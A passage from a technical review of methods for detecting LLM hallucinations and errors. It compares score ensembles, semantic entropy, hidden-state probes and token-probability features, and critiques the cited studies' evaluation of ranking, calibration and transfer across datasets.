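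Bakman and colleagues also repeated their experiment without the two scores that need training, one of which was the SAPLMA probe. For GPT-4o-mini, which does not expose hidden states, this left fifteen scores based on sampling, token probabilities and self-assessment. The standardised average had a PRR of 0.82 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.74 for the best single score. On GSM8K, the average had a PRR of 0.63 and the best single score had 0.64. The results for Llama 3 8B were similar, with a gain of 0.06 on TriviaQA and a loss of 0.03 on GSM8K.

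For GPT-4o-mini, a linear combination with weights fitted to 100 labelled answers scored 0.77 on TriviaQA and 0.58 on GSM8K, about 0.05 less than the plain average on each. With fifteen overlapping inputs and so few labels, the fitted weights can easily reflect noise rather than real differences between the scores. Converting each score to a probability before fitting helped on GSM8K, but the combination still stayed within 0.02 of the best single score for both models.

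### Four models and nine datasets

Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard (2026), in *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?*, ran a much larger test. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, all closed models, and nine datasets:

- two sets of mathematics problems, BigMath and OpenR1-Math
- two sets of factual questions, HotpotQA, which requires facts from several articles, and SimpleQA, on which most models do badly
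- DROP, a reading comprehension test
- two sets of programming problems from LiveCodeBench
- paragraphs about rivers and about edible mushrooms, split into separate claims

They sampled ten extra answers to every prompt. For short answers, the ensemble combined 19 scores: six token-probability scores, seven measures of agreement, four scores that use both, verbalized confidence and P(True). Programs and claims required different scores. One score for a claim is the average probability that a sampled paragraph supports it.

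Chauhan and colleagues compared four ways of combining the scores: logistic regression, the weighted average from Bouchard and Chauhan's earlier work, a random forest and gradient boosting. A random forest averages many decision trees built on random parts of the data, while gradient boosting adds trees one after another to correct earlier errors. They randomly split each dataset into 70% for training and 30% for testing, repeated this 25 times and averaged the results. They chose all settings, such as tree depth, by cross-validation on the training data.

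With the two programming sets pooled, there are eight test sets and 32 combinations of model and test set. The best ensemble had a higher AUROC than the best single score in 30 of the 32. The exceptions were BigMath with Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.85 against 0.86) and SimpleQA with GPT-4o-mini (0.78 for both). On short answers, the average gain was about 0.03, and the largest was 0.07, for Gemini 2.5 Pro on OpenR1-Math. On programming and long paragraphs, the gains were between 0.01 and 0.04.

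Gains appeared with as few as 100 labelled answers. The weighted average often stopped improving at 100 to 200 labels and logistic regression at 200 to 300, while the tree-based methods needed 300 to 500. How useful 100 labels are probably depends on how many of the answers are wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 93% of the HotpotQA questions right, so 100 of its answers contain only about seven errors. On SimpleQA, 100 of GPT-4o-mini's answers contain only about eight correct ones.

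The baseline is demanding because some of the single scores are already combinations. One of these, CoCoA, was the best single score in three cases, including HotpotQA with Gemini 2.5 Pro, where it had an AUROC of 0.81. In the original CoCoA, Vashurin and colleagues multiply uncertainties, whereas Chauhan and colleagues multiply confidences, and the two versions can rank answers differently. Suppose one answer has an average token probability of 0.5 and perfect agreement, and another has 0.9 for both. Multiplying uncertainties gives 0 and about 0.01, which favours the first answer, because one very confident signal is enough to make an answer look safe. Multiplying confidences gives 0.50 and 0.81, which favours the second, because one doubtful signal is enough to make an answer look risky.

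### Choosing the best ensemble after the fact

Chauhan and colleagues chose the best single score by its AUROC on the test answers, which a developer could not do in practice. They argue that the ensemble's advantage over a score chosen in advance would be at least as large. But their "best ensemble" is also the best of four methods, and they describe no validation step for choosing among them. Choosing on test data therefore helps both the single scores and the ensembles, though it probably helps the single scores more, since there are up to 19 of them. The figure of 30 out of 32 also does not describe any one ensemble method.

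Their full results list the AUROC of every method, which allows a check. The table counts how often each method, when used throughout, beats the best single score. The published figures have two decimals, so very small differences count as ties.

| Method | Better | Equal | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 25 | 5 | 2 |
| Weighted average | 24 | 6 | 2 |
| Random forest | 24 | 5 | 3 |
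| Gradient boosting | 19 | 6 | 7 |

The main finding holds, though less strongly. A developer who had chosen logistic regression beforehand would have beaten the best single score in about three-quarters of cases and done worse in only two, both on mathematics with Gemini 2.5 Flash. In those two cases, P(True) alone had an AUROC of 0.86 on each dataset, and logistic regression had 0.83 and 0.85.

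Logistic regression did much worse in Bouchard and Chauhan's earlier experiments, where most of the individual scores beat it. The later study used cross-validation to choose how strongly to penalise large weights, which may explain some of the improvement. It also used different models and a different set of scores, so the cause is unclear.

The best ensemble had the lowest ECE in 29 of 32 cases, and its ECE never exceeded 0.06. But most of this improvement in calibration may come from fitting the ensembles to labels, which the single scores were not, rather than from combining scores. The labels show how often the model is right. On SimpleQA, GPT-4o answered only 27% of questions correctly, and its verbalized confidence had an ECE of 0.49. The logistic regression ensemble reduced this to 0.05, while the weighted average, which cannot shift all its scores up or down, had an ECE of 0.32.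 Fitting a logistic regression to a single score with the same labels would also correct that score's overall level.

### What the ensemble loses without token probabilities

Chauhan and colleagues also trained ensembles on subsets of the scores, using the five short-answer datasets. One ensemble used only scores that can be computed from text, which are the agreement measures and verbalized confidence. Another used only the six token-probability scores, with no extra samples. The table gives the average AUROC over the four models.

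| Dataset | Best single score | Token-probability ensemble | Text-only ensemble | Full ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigMath | 0.842 | 0.790 | 0.817 | 0.866 |
| OpenR1-Math | 0.811 | 0.736 | 0.791 | 0.849 |
| DROP | 0.687 | 0.676 | 0.703 | 0.738 |
| HotpotQA | 0.780 | 0.746 | 0.795 | 0.805 |
| SimpleQA | 0.821 | 0.696 | 0.827 | 0.838 |

The text-only ensemble beat the best text-only score in 19 of 20 cases, but it beat the best single score of any kind in only 10. Chauhan and colleagues conclude that it is nearly as effective as the full ensemble. Their results support this for factual questions, where the average gap between the two ensembles was about 0.01. On the two mathematics datasets the gap was about 0.05, which is larger than the full ensemble's advantage over the best single score.

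Much of the text-only ensemble's loss in AUROC on mathematics with Gemini 2.5 Flash probably comes from leaving out P(True), the strongest single score on both datasets. Computing P(True) directly requires token probabilities. On OpenR1-Math, the text-only ensemble had an AUROC of 0.785, compared with 0.861 for P(True) alone and 0.902 for the full ensemble. A developer with access only to text might recover some of this loss by estimating P(True) from repeated replies.

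The token-probability ensemble beat its best component in 11 of 20 cases. All six of its scores summarise the probabilities from a single answer, so they tend to be wrong on the same questions, and combining them adds little. The result also depends on the model, as eight of the 11 wins came from the two GPT models. On SimpleQA, the ensemble had an AUROC of 0.85 for GPT-4o but only 0.54 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, barely better than guessing. A developer who tunes the weights for one model and then switches to another could therefore put a lot of weight on a signal that no longer works.

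On HotpotQA with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the text-only ensemble did better than the full one, at 0.857 against 0.822. Extra inputs can hurt performance when errors are scarce, and only about 49 of the 700 training answers were wrong. Several of the added scores were also close to useless on this dataset. For example, the version of semantic entropy that uses token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.50.

However, the comparison is doubtful. The published AUROC is 0.828 for the best text-only score but 0.818 for the best score overall. The best overall score cannot be lower if both come from the same answers and splits, because the full set includes every text-only score. The same inconsistency appears in three other cases, where the gap is at most 0.004. The two ensembles may therefore have been tested under slightly different conditions.

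The sample is also small, with only about 21 wrong answers in each test part and about 70 in the whole dataset. With 70 wrong answers, an AUROC near 0.82 has a standard error of about 0.03, almost as large as the difference between the two ensembles. The published confidence intervals are narrower, at 0.01 to 0.02 on either side, because they describe variation between random splits of the same 1,000 questions. The result is a reason to test a smaller set of inputs when wrong answers are rare, but it does not show that token probabilities make an ensemble worse.

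### Training on a companion dataset

Chauhan and colleagues tested near shift by training each ensemble on one dataset and testing it on another from the same domain. They then swapped the training and test sets for the two mathematics sets, the two sets of factual questions, and the paragraphs on rivers and mushrooms. They tested programming in one direction only, because one set was small. Across four models, this makes 28 tests.

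The transferred ensemble beat the best single score in 23 of 28 cases, tied in 2 and lost in 3. It lost narrowly, scoring 0.85 against 0.86 on BigMath with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.77 against 0.78 on SimpleQA with GPT-4o-mini, and 0.79 against 0.81 on programming with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Compared with an ensemble trained on the test dataset itself, the transferred one did no worse in 13 cases and was never more than 0.03 lower.

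This is good evidence that a combination can keep working under near shift, since the strength of the signals sometimes changed a lot between paired datasets. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, sequence probability's AUROC fell from 0.76 on HotpotQA to 0.61 on SimpleQA, while semantic entropy's rose from 0.69 to 0.82. An ensemble of 19 scores can spread its weight widely enough that a change in any one of them doesn't make it fail.

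The result again looks somewhat better than a developer should expect, because Chauhan and colleagues picked the best of the four methods separately for the transferred ensemble and for the one trained on the test dataset. A developer with no labels from the new dataset would have to choose a method beforehand, and their ensemble might lose more than 0.03 or win fewer than 23 times. The published tables do not give transfer results for each method, so the number of wins for logistic regression alone is unknown.

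The transfer results also measure only how well the ensembles rank answers, not whether their probabilities are accurate. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 93% of the HotpotQA questions correctly but only 31% of the SimpleQA questions, so the probabilities from an ensemble trained on HotpotQA would probably be far too high on SimpleQA unless the developer corrected them for the lower base rate.

All of these transfers stay within one domain, and the two long-form datasets even use the same prompt with a different subject. Chauhan and colleagues did not test transfer from mathematics to factual questions or from one model's answers to another's, and they warn that performance could fall much further in such cases. They also could not include hidden-state probes, because all four models are closed, and this limits what their transfer result implies for probes. None of the scores in their ensembles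 was trained on the labelled answers, so only the learned combination could fit a new dataset poorly. A probe is trained on labelled answers, so it could fit poorly as well.

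## Semantic entropy combined with a correctness probe

When a model's weights are open, a developer can train a probe and combine it with sampling consistency. *Efficient and Effective Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs* (Xiong, Santilli and colleagues, 2024) compared many correctness predictors on six datasets, using six models and two prompt styles. The methods correlated only moderately with each other, which is a reason to expect a gain from combining them. Probes did well mainly on mathematical reasoning and truthfulness tests, while methods that sample several answers had a clear advantage only on knowledge questions.

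Xiong and colleagues then combined several features of a single answer, and the combination matched or beat the best existing methods. They used no extra samples, so they did not test a probe together with sampling. Their results also differed by task, which suggests a problem for transfer. If sampling is the stronger signal on trivia and probes are stronger on mathematics, weights fitted to one will work poorly on the other.

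### Semantic entropy probes

Sampling ten answers to every question is expensive. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, avoid this cost by training a classifier to predict semantic entropy from hidden states. It is built like a correctness probe but learns a different target:

1. The model answers each training question once, and the researcher stores one layer's hidden state at one token.
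2. The model answers ten more times with more randomness, and the researcher computes the discrete semantic entropy of those answers.
3. A cut-off divides the questions into a high-entropy and a low-entropy group. Kossen and colleagues choose the cut-off that keeps the values within each group as close as possible to the group's average.
4. A logistic regression learns to predict the group from the hidden state.

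After training, the probe needs only one hidden state per question, taken from the end of either the question or the answer. Training requires no reference answers, because the labels come from the model's own samples.

With short answers, these probes predicted high entropy with an AUROC of roughly 0.7 to 0.95, depending on the model and dataset. To check that the predictions followed the model's uncertainty, Kossen and colleagues paired each TriviaQA question with a passage that contained the answer. The accuracy of Llama 2 7B rose from 26% to 78%, and its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions also fell, although the probe had been trained on questions without such passages. Results on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, were less convincing. Probes did very well even on early layers, probably because many of the questions ask for yes or no. Such questions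 allow few different answers, so a probe can predict low entropy by recognising the format.

Kossen and colleagues also used the entropy probe to predict correctness and compared it with a probe trained on correctness labels. On datasets included in training, the two performed about equally, with average differences in AUROC between −0.02 and 0.03. On datasets excluded from training, the entropy probe's AUROC was higher by 0.02 to 0.11 on average, though it still did worse than semantic entropy computed from samples. Kossen and colleagues suggest that a correctness probe may learn features specific to its training data, such as which subjects the model knows well. All four of their datasets consist of questions with factual answers, so these results test transfer only between similar datasets.

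### Four small models on trivia and medicine

Phillips and colleagues tested the full combination of sampling and a correctness probe. They used four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and 1,000 questions from each of TriviaQA, BioASQ and MedicalQA. For each question, each model gave one answer with little randomness and ten answers with more randomness. A language model judged the first answer for correctness, and the other ten were used to calculate discrete semantic entropy. For each model and dataset, they used 70% of the questions for training, 15% for setting cut-offs and 15% for testing. They combined the two signals with the logistic regression described earlier.

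The table gives their AUROCs on TriviaQA. The last column is the rank correlation between semantic entropy and the probe, which would be 1 if both ranked the questions in the same order.

| Model | Semantic entropy | Probe | Combination | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.813 | 0.863 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.888 | 0.910 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 | 0.785 | 0.34 |
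| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.750 | 0.796 | 0.50 |

The better single signal depends on the model, even though all four models answered the same questions. Combining the signals works better than using either alone for Qwen and Gemma, but semantic entropy alone works better than the combination for Llama and Ministral.

Results were split in the same way on the other two datasets. The combination beat the probe in all 12 pairings of model and dataset, but it beat semantic entropy in only five: Qwen on all three datasets, and Gemma on TriviaQA and MedicalQA. Averaged over the four models, adding the probe to semantic entropy raised AUROC from 0.83 to 0.84 on TriviaQA but lowered it from 0.76 to 0.74 on BioASQ and from 0.70 to 0.69 on MedicalQA.

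In tests by Phillips and colleagues, adding the correctness probe raised the average AUROC of both a token-probability score and a semantic entropy probe on all three datasets. Both signals take less compute than semantic entropy. The paper describes the improvement over entropy-based methods as consistent across datasets, but for semantic entropy itself, its figures support this only on TriviaQA.

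Combining the two probes is useful when sampling takes too much compute. On TriviaQA, the combination had an average AUROC of 0.82, almost as high as semantic entropy alone, without generating any extra answers. On BioASQ and MedicalQA, its AUROC was 0.03 to 0.04 lower than that of semantic entropy. Both probes use hidden states, so the combination has no independent evidence from sampling when it scores a new question. Its gain over a single probe may come from the extra training signal, since 700 correctness labels are few for a classifier with thousands of inputs.

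### Wrong answers with zero entropy

When a model gives the same answer in every sample, semantic entropy is 0 whether or not the answer is correct. The reason to add a probe is that it can still rank these answers by how likely they are to be correct, as it did for Qwen.

Suppose a test has 100 correct and 100 wrong answers, and 70 of the correct and 30 of the wrong ones have zero entropy. Of the 10,000 pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, 2,100 are ties, and AUROC counts each tie as half. If the probe ranks 75% of the tied pairs correctly, using it only to break ties adds 2,100 × 0.25 / 10,000, or about 0.05, to the AUROC. Breaking ties this way can't lower the AUROC as long as the probe does better than chance on the tied answers, whereas a weighted sum can, because it also reorders answers that entropy had already separated.

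Common misconceptions produce many of these errors. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.58 for semantic entropy and 0.77 to 0.92 for probes on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly. It used only five samples per question and fairly little randomness, so the samples had less chance to disagree. But *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found the same contrast with 15 samples on errors that every sample repeated.

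Larger models also make such errors. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) sampled ten or more answers per question from GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 70B. The share of wrongly answered questions for which all samples fell into one group ranged from 39% on a set of ambiguous questions to 99% on summaries of financial texts. Reasoning may make these errors more common. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) found that a model's wrong answers match each other more often when its reasoning mode is on.

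Some of this apparent agreement comes from the grouping method. Pawar and colleagues put two answers in the same group when their similarity score passes a threshold, so two long summaries can be grouped together even if they give different figures. For GPT-5.4 on the financial summaries, standard semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.49, while a version that uses graded similarity instead of groups had 0.75. Answers within the same group evidently did differ. In such cases, a better measure of agreement may help as much as a second signal.

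Pawar and colleagues combined entropy with token probabilities and did not use hidden states. Their methods included a gate, which uses entropy when the samples form several groups and a classifier on token probabilities when they form only one, and a stacked classifier, which uses both entropy and token probabilities for every question. Across 26 pairings of model and dataset, the stacked classifier did best or tied for best in 11 and the gate in three. The gate may suffer because it ranks raw entropies and predicted probabilities on a single list, although their scales differ. For example, a unanimous answer with a predicted risk of 0.4 would rank as riskier than an answer with a nine-to-one split, which has an entropy of about 0.33.

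Token probabilities could not identify every error when all the sampled answers fell into a single group. Depending on the dataset, 21% to 56% of these wrong answers had lower token-based uncertainty than the typical correct one.

### Risk, coverage and target error rates

Phillips and colleagues judge the predictors mainly by how well they support selective prediction. In selective prediction, a system answers when the estimated risk of error is low and abstains otherwise. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. A risk-coverage curve shows how risk changes as the system answers more questions.

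Suppose a predictor orders ten answers from least to most risky, and the fourth, seventh, ninth and tenth are wrong. At 30% coverage the risk is 0, at 60% it is 17%, and at full coverage it is 40%. Averaging the risk over all ten coverage levels gives an area of 0.19 under the curve. A perfect ordering, with all six correct answers first, would give 0.11. The difference, 0.08, is the excess area under the risk-coverage curve (E-AURC), and lower values are better.

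Target calibration error (TCE) measures how closely a system keeps to a stated error rate. For each target between 5% and 30%, Phillips and colleagues find the most permissive cut-off that meets the target on the calibration questions, apply it to the test questions, and record the gap between the target and the actual risk. TCE is the average of these gaps. If the target is 10% and 16% of the accepted answers are wrong, the gap is 0.06. A risk of 4% would give the same gap, even though the system would be making fewer errors than the target allows.

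Zero-entropy errors limit how far a cut-off on entropy can reduce risk. Suppose 60 of 150 answers have zero entropy and 12 of those are wrong. The strictest cut-off that accepts any answers accepts all 60, so the risk can't go below 20% unless the system stops answering. A probe can split this group and make a lower risk possible.

Ministral's results on BioASQ fit this explanation. The model answered only about half of the questions correctly. With entropy-based scores, its risk did not fall below 15% at any useful coverage, and cut-offs tuned to strict targets let through far more errors than intended. Adding the probe kept the risk closer to the target. For semantic entropy, it reduced TCE from 0.071 to 0.061 and E-AURC from 0.132 to 0.114, but it also reduced AUROC from 0.811 to 0.791. The combination was therefore worse at ranking answers overall but better at selecting a small set of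 safe ones, which a medical system that often abstains would need.

This advantage was not consistent. The table shows in how many of the 12 pairings the combination of semantic entropy and the probe did better than each signal alone.

| Measure | Better than semantic entropy | Better than the probe | Better than both |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 5 | 12 | 5 |
| E-AURC | 7 | 11 | 6 |
| TCE | 5 | 7 | 5 |

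A high AUROC did not ensure a low TCE. The combination had its highest AUROC for Qwen on TriviaQA, but its TCE was 0.077, compared with 0.045 for semantic entropy alone. For Qwen on BioASQ, adding the probe raised AUROC slightly but almost doubled TCE, from 0.197 to 0.389. The average TCE on TriviaQA improved from 0.084 to 0.053, but only because Gemma's improved greatly. The average for the other three models became slightly worse.

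These figures are imprecise because each calibration set has only 150 questions, and at strict targets the system may accept only a few dozen of them. If it accepts 40, two errors meet a 5% error target, but a third raises the error rate to 7.5%.

Phillips and colleagues name semantic entropy on MedicalQA as the clearest exception to their main result. Combining it with the correctness probe raised the average TCE from 0.411 to 0.494. They attribute this to the difficulty of the questions, since the models answered only 17% to 23% correctly. But Gemma had the lowest accuracy of the four models and the best probe, with an AUROC of 0.755, which the combination raised to 0.789. Low accuracy alone therefore cannot explain why the probe failed for Ministral.

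Gemma's higher AUROC on MedicalQA had little practical value. Phillips and colleagues set a system's risk to the model's overall error rate when the system answers nothing, so a system that abstained at every target would have about the same TCE as the combination's 0.657. Because 83% of the answers were wrong, even a fairly good ranking may not yield a group of answers with a risk below 30%.

### Too much weight on the probe

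The combination beat semantic entropy alone in all five pairings where the probe's AUROC was higher, equal or at most 0.01 lower, and lost in all seven where it was at least 0.03 lower. Most of the individual differences could be due to chance, since most standard errors are between 0.02 and 0.06, but the pattern suggests that the combiner gave the probe too much weight.

The normal model from the earlier section gives a rough estimate of the weights. For Llama on TriviaQA, assuming a correlation of 0.5 within each class, equal weights would produce an AUROC of about 0.886, slightly above the 0.884 of semantic entropy alone. The combination's actual AUROC of 0.863 corresponds to giving the probe about two and a half times the weight of entropy. A lower correlation would imply an even greater imbalance. The probe was probably overweighted because Phillips and colleagues did not use held-out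 probe scores to fit the combiner.

Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, fitted their combiner to held-out scores instead. They first built a strong predictor from the prompt, the text and format of the answer, token probabilities and sampling consistency, then measured what hidden states added. They tested Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on two cybersecurity tasks: answering multiple-choice questions and giving the catalogue number of an attack technique or software weakness. They also included stated confidence in the second task, so the predictor for that task used all three kinds of signal.

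On multiple choice, combining hidden states with the other signals worked better than using either alone. The combination's AUROC for Qwen was 0.849, compared with 0.820 without hidden states and 0.829 for hidden states alone. For Llama, the three figures were 0.806, 0.747 and 0.792. On the catalogue task, hidden states added only 0.002 to the AUROC for Qwen and 0.004 for Llama, because the other signals already had AUROCs of 0.97 to 0.99. Much of that performance came from recognising particular catalogue numbers, some of which appeared in both the training and the test data. The catalogue number alone gave an AUROC of 0.983 for Qwen.

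The gain from hidden states also depends on how much the other signals already capture. When Li and colleagues added Llama's full written response to the multiple-choice predictor, the contribution of hidden states fell from 0.060 to 0.039. When they left out token probabilities and sampling consistency, hidden states contributed more, but the final predictor was worse. A large gain over a weak baseline may therefore be weak evidence of how useful a probe is alongside good sampling.

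Li and colleagues' combination beat its best component in all four of their main tests, plausibly because they fitted it on held-out scores. But their experiment also used different models, tasks and inputs from Phillips and colleagues', and about twice as many multiple-choice questions for training. Refitting Phillips and colleagues' combiner on held-out probe scores would isolate the effect of using held-out scores.

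### Training and testing on the same dataset

Both experiments train and test on questions from the same dataset. They show that a probe can add information to sampling on familiar data, at least for some models, but they don't test whether the learned weights work on other datasets. Phillips and colleagues used the same four models on three datasets, but they trained new probes and weights and set new cut-offs for each dataset. With little new data, transfer could be tested directly by fitting the probe and the combiner on TriviaQA, freezing them, and comparing the combination with semantic entropy on BioASQ and MedicalQA.

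Kossen and colleagues' results give a reason to expect a loss in such a test. Their correctness probes performed worse relative to entropy probes when the dataset changed, while semantic entropy itself has no trained weights that depend on the old questions. A combiner that already gives the correctness probe too much weight on familiar questions would then rely most on the signal that had weakened more. Althoubi also reports that a learned combination of six confidence signals, fitted on mathematics problems, brought no improvement out of domain.

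## Hidden states combined with token-probability features across question-answering tasks

Two related studies combined hidden states with token probabilities, training predictors on one dataset and testing them on another. Neither used sampling or verbalized confidence, so their predictors need only one answer per question.

### A random forest on activations and token probabilities

*Uncertainty Estimation and Quantification for LLMs* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) trains a random forest to predict whether an answer is correct. For free-text answers, 20 of its inputs summarise token probabilities, such as the average and maximum negative log-probability. Some use entropy, which here measures how widely the model spreads probability over possible next tokens, rather than how much repeated samples differ. The other inputs are activations from a middle layer, at the last token of the question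 and the last token of the answer. Llama 2 7B has 8,192 of these activations, and the method keeps the 300 that best predict correctness on the training data.

Liu, Pan and colleagues compared this combination with a forest that uses only the token-probability features. On in-distribution data, the combination had the higher AUROC in all 12 pairings of model and dataset. They then trained both forests on TriviaQA and tested them on CoQA, a set of questions about passages, and vice versa. The last column of the table gives the in-distribution gain for comparison.

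| Model | Tested on | Token probabilities alone | Combination | Gain | Gain in-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | TriviaQA | 0.861 | 0.861 | 0.000 | 0.016 |
| Gemma 7B | CoQA | 0.722 | 0.730 | 0.008 | 0.025 |
| Llama 3 8B | TriviaQA | 0.859 | 0.863 | 0.004 | 0.013 |
| Llama 3 8B | CoQA | 0.714 | 0.725 | 0.011 | 0.032 |
| Llama 2 7B | TriviaQA | 0.801 | 0.881 | 0.080 | 0.086 |
| Llama 2 7B | CoQA | 0.623 | 0.764 | 0.141 | 0.140 |

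The combination never did worse than token probabilities alone. But the average gain for Gemma and Llama 3 shrank from about 0.02 to about 0.006, so the hidden states added very little on the new dataset. The gain for Llama 2 stayed large, but it may not depend on Llama 2's own hidden states. When Liu, Pan and colleagues fed Llama 2's answers to Gemma 7B and used Gemma's activations and probabilities instead, the transferred forest scored 0.825 on CoQA. Much of what the forest detected was therefore probably in the text of the answers.

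They also tested a milder shift using MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They trained on one group of subjects and tested on the rest. The combination beat token probabilities alone in all six tests, by 0.008 to 0.053.

### Six datasets and three kinds of task

Ha and Vo (2025), in *Toward Better Generalisation in Uncertainty Estimators*, applied a similar forest to more distant tasks. They used Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, with one multiple-choice and one short-answer dataset for each kind of task.

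| Kind of task | Multiple choice | Short answer |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | MMLU | TriviaQA |
| Reading comprehension | RACE | SQuAD |
| Commonsense reasoning | SWAG | Winogrande |

Ha and Vo's probe is a forest that takes 4,096 activations as input, from one middle layer at the last token of the answer. For multiple choice, the combined version adds five token-probability features, which are the probabilities of the four options, sorted from highest to lowest, and their entropy. For short answers, it adds four, which are the average and maximum of the tokens' negative log-probabilities and the average and maximum of their entropies. Ha and Vo call these features "data-agnostic" because they don't depend on the task. But the features differ between the two answer formats, so a forest trained on TriviaQA can be tested on SQuAD but not on MMLU.

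Ha and Vo write "B-A" for a forest trained on A and tested on B, so "TriviaQA-Squad" is a forest trained on SQuAD and tested on TriviaQA. The table gives the AUROCs for Llama on short answers.

| Trained on | Tested on | Hidden states alone | With token-probability features | Hidden states alone, in-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | TriviaQA | 0.669 | 0.782 | 0.796 |
| TriviaQA | SQuAD | 0.733 | 0.789 | 0.798 |
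| Winogrande | TriviaQA | 0.565 | 0.634 | 0.796 |
| Winogrande | SQuAD | 0.571 | 0.598 | 0.798 |
| TriviaQA | Winogrande | 0.549 | 0.587 | 0.777 |
| SQuAD | Winogrande | 0.553 | 0.584 | 0.777 |

When the forest is trained on TriviaQA and tested on SQuAD, or the reverse, the four added features bring its performance almost back to the in-distribution level. When Winogrande is the training or test set, the probe's performance falls most of the way to chance, and the added features recover little of the loss.

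The other results follow the same pattern. Across both models and both formats, the eight transfers between factual questions and reading comprehension have an average AUROC of 0.713 for the probe alone and 0.759 with the added features, compared with 0.782 for probes trained on the test dataset. The features thus recover about two-thirds of the AUROC lost in transfer. In the 16 transfers to or from a commonsense dataset, the average is 0.589 for the probe alone, 0.613 with the added features and 0.796 for probes trained on the test dataset, so the features recover only about an eighth of the loss.

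Ha and Vo treat factual questions and reading comprehension as different tasks, but the shift between them is probably smaller than the shift between either one and commonsense questions. When they projected the hidden states onto two dimensions, the factual and reading comprehension datasets lay closer to each other than to the commonsense datasets. Training the probe on two datasets at once helped little, changing its AUROC by between −0.036 and +0.019 compared with training on the better of the two alone.

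### How consistent the improvement is

Ha and Vo report 36 transfer settings, including those with pooled training sets. Adding the token-probability features raised accuracy in 33 of them and AUROC in 32. (The paper's text assigns two of its four accuracy counts to the wrong answer format, but the tables are clear.) AUROC fell by 0.005 to 0.025 in the other four settings, all of which used Llama on multiple choice with SWAG as the training or test set. Each of these test sets has 2,000 answers, so an AUROC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.013 if roughly half the answers are correct. The smaller losses are therefore indistinguishable from no change.

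Ha and Vo focus on accuracy at a fixed cut-off of 0.5, which can exaggerate the improvement. For Mistral, trained on TriviaQA and tested on SQuAD, accuracy rose from 0.638 to 0.736 while AUROC rose only from 0.787 to 0.826. Part of the accuracy gain probably came from the new scores happening to suit the 0.5 cut-off better, and a developer could get that part by moving the cut-off instead.

The far transfers are unstable at the level of individual answers. When Ha and Vo trained on SWAG and tested on RACE with Llama, the added features corrected the forest's prediction on 473 of the 2,000 answers and made it wrong on 443. Nearly half of the predictions changed, for a net gain of 30. Between MMLU and RACE, fewer predictions changed and a larger share of the changes were improvements. With RACE as the training set, for example, 251 predictions were corrected and 199 became wrong.

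Calibration, measured by ECE, worsened in 30 of the 36 settings. For Llama trained on SQuAD and tested on TriviaQA, ECE nearly doubled, from 0.082 to 0.154. Ha and Vo consider such differences negligible because every value is below 0.2, but that seems too lenient for a system that has to keep to a stated error rate. However, some of the lowest values came from almost useless forests. The probe trained on MMLU, for example, had an ECE of 0.013 and an AUROC of 0.547 on SWAG, presumably because its scores barely varied. As the ranking improves, the scores should spread further apart, and a forest that averages many trees often spreads them too little. Recalibration could correct this, but it would require labelled answers from the new dataset.

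### A few general features among thousands of hidden units

According to Ha and Vo, the added features help so little on some tasks because the forest gives them too little weight. They measured each feature's contribution with SHAP values, which divide a prediction among the input features according to how much each one moved it. They averaged the size of these values over a test set from the same dataset as the training data, for three versions of the forest: one with the 300 hidden units most correlated with correctness, one with all 4,096 units of a layer, and one with the 20,480 units of five layers. The table shows the results for Mistral on MMLU.

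| Hidden units | All five token-probability features together | Strongest token-probability feature | Strongest hidden unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.172 | 0.052 | 0.005 |
| 4,096 | 0.050 | 0.011 | 0.003 |
| 20,480 | 0.011 | 0.003 | 0.001 |

The same five features account for about 16 times as large a share of the prediction when combined with 300 hidden units as when combined with 20,480. They rank at or near the top in all three versions, but their share shrinks as the hidden units increasingly outnumber them.

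Random forests can produce this dilution because each split in a tree usually considers only a random subset of the features. *Unbiased Feature Selection in Learning Random Forests for High-Dimensional Data* explains that with thousands of features, uninformative ones often dominate the subset and the tree becomes less accurate. Liu, Pan and colleagues let each split consider 45 features. Ha and Vo's paper does not specify this setting, but if they kept it at 45, at least one of the five token-probability features would be available at about 55% of splits with 300 hidden units, 5% with 4,096 and 1% with 20,480. At all other splits, the tree would have to use a hidden unit even if a token probability were more informative.

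Ha and Vo therefore expected the added features to raise accuracy most with 300 hidden units, less with one full layer and least with five layers. This order held in 24 of the 36 settings, with three of nine for Llama on multiple choice and seven of nine for each of the other groups. Liu, Pan and colleagues had already kept only 300 units, so the forest with a full layer departs from the original design. Pruning has a weakness under distribution shift, because it selects the units that best predict correctness on the training dataset, and some of those may fail on other datasets.

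Llama on SWAG is the clear exception to the usual ranking, because the token-probability features did not come first in any of the three versions. The other commonsense results are mixed. For Mistral on SWAG with 300 hidden units, one token-probability feature ranked first and another 84th. Ha and Vo suggest that hidden states on commonsense tasks may contain the same information as the token probabilities, so the forest would gain little from using both.

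But underweighting can't explain most of the losses in AUROC. In three of the four, the forest was trained on MMLU, RACE or both and tested on SWAG. The token-probability features consistently ranked at the top on MMLU and RACE, so these forests did rely on them, yet adding the features lowered AUROC on SWAG. More likely, Llama's token probabilities are weak predictors of which of its SWAG answers are right, or they relate to correctness differently there, so giving them more weight would not have helped.

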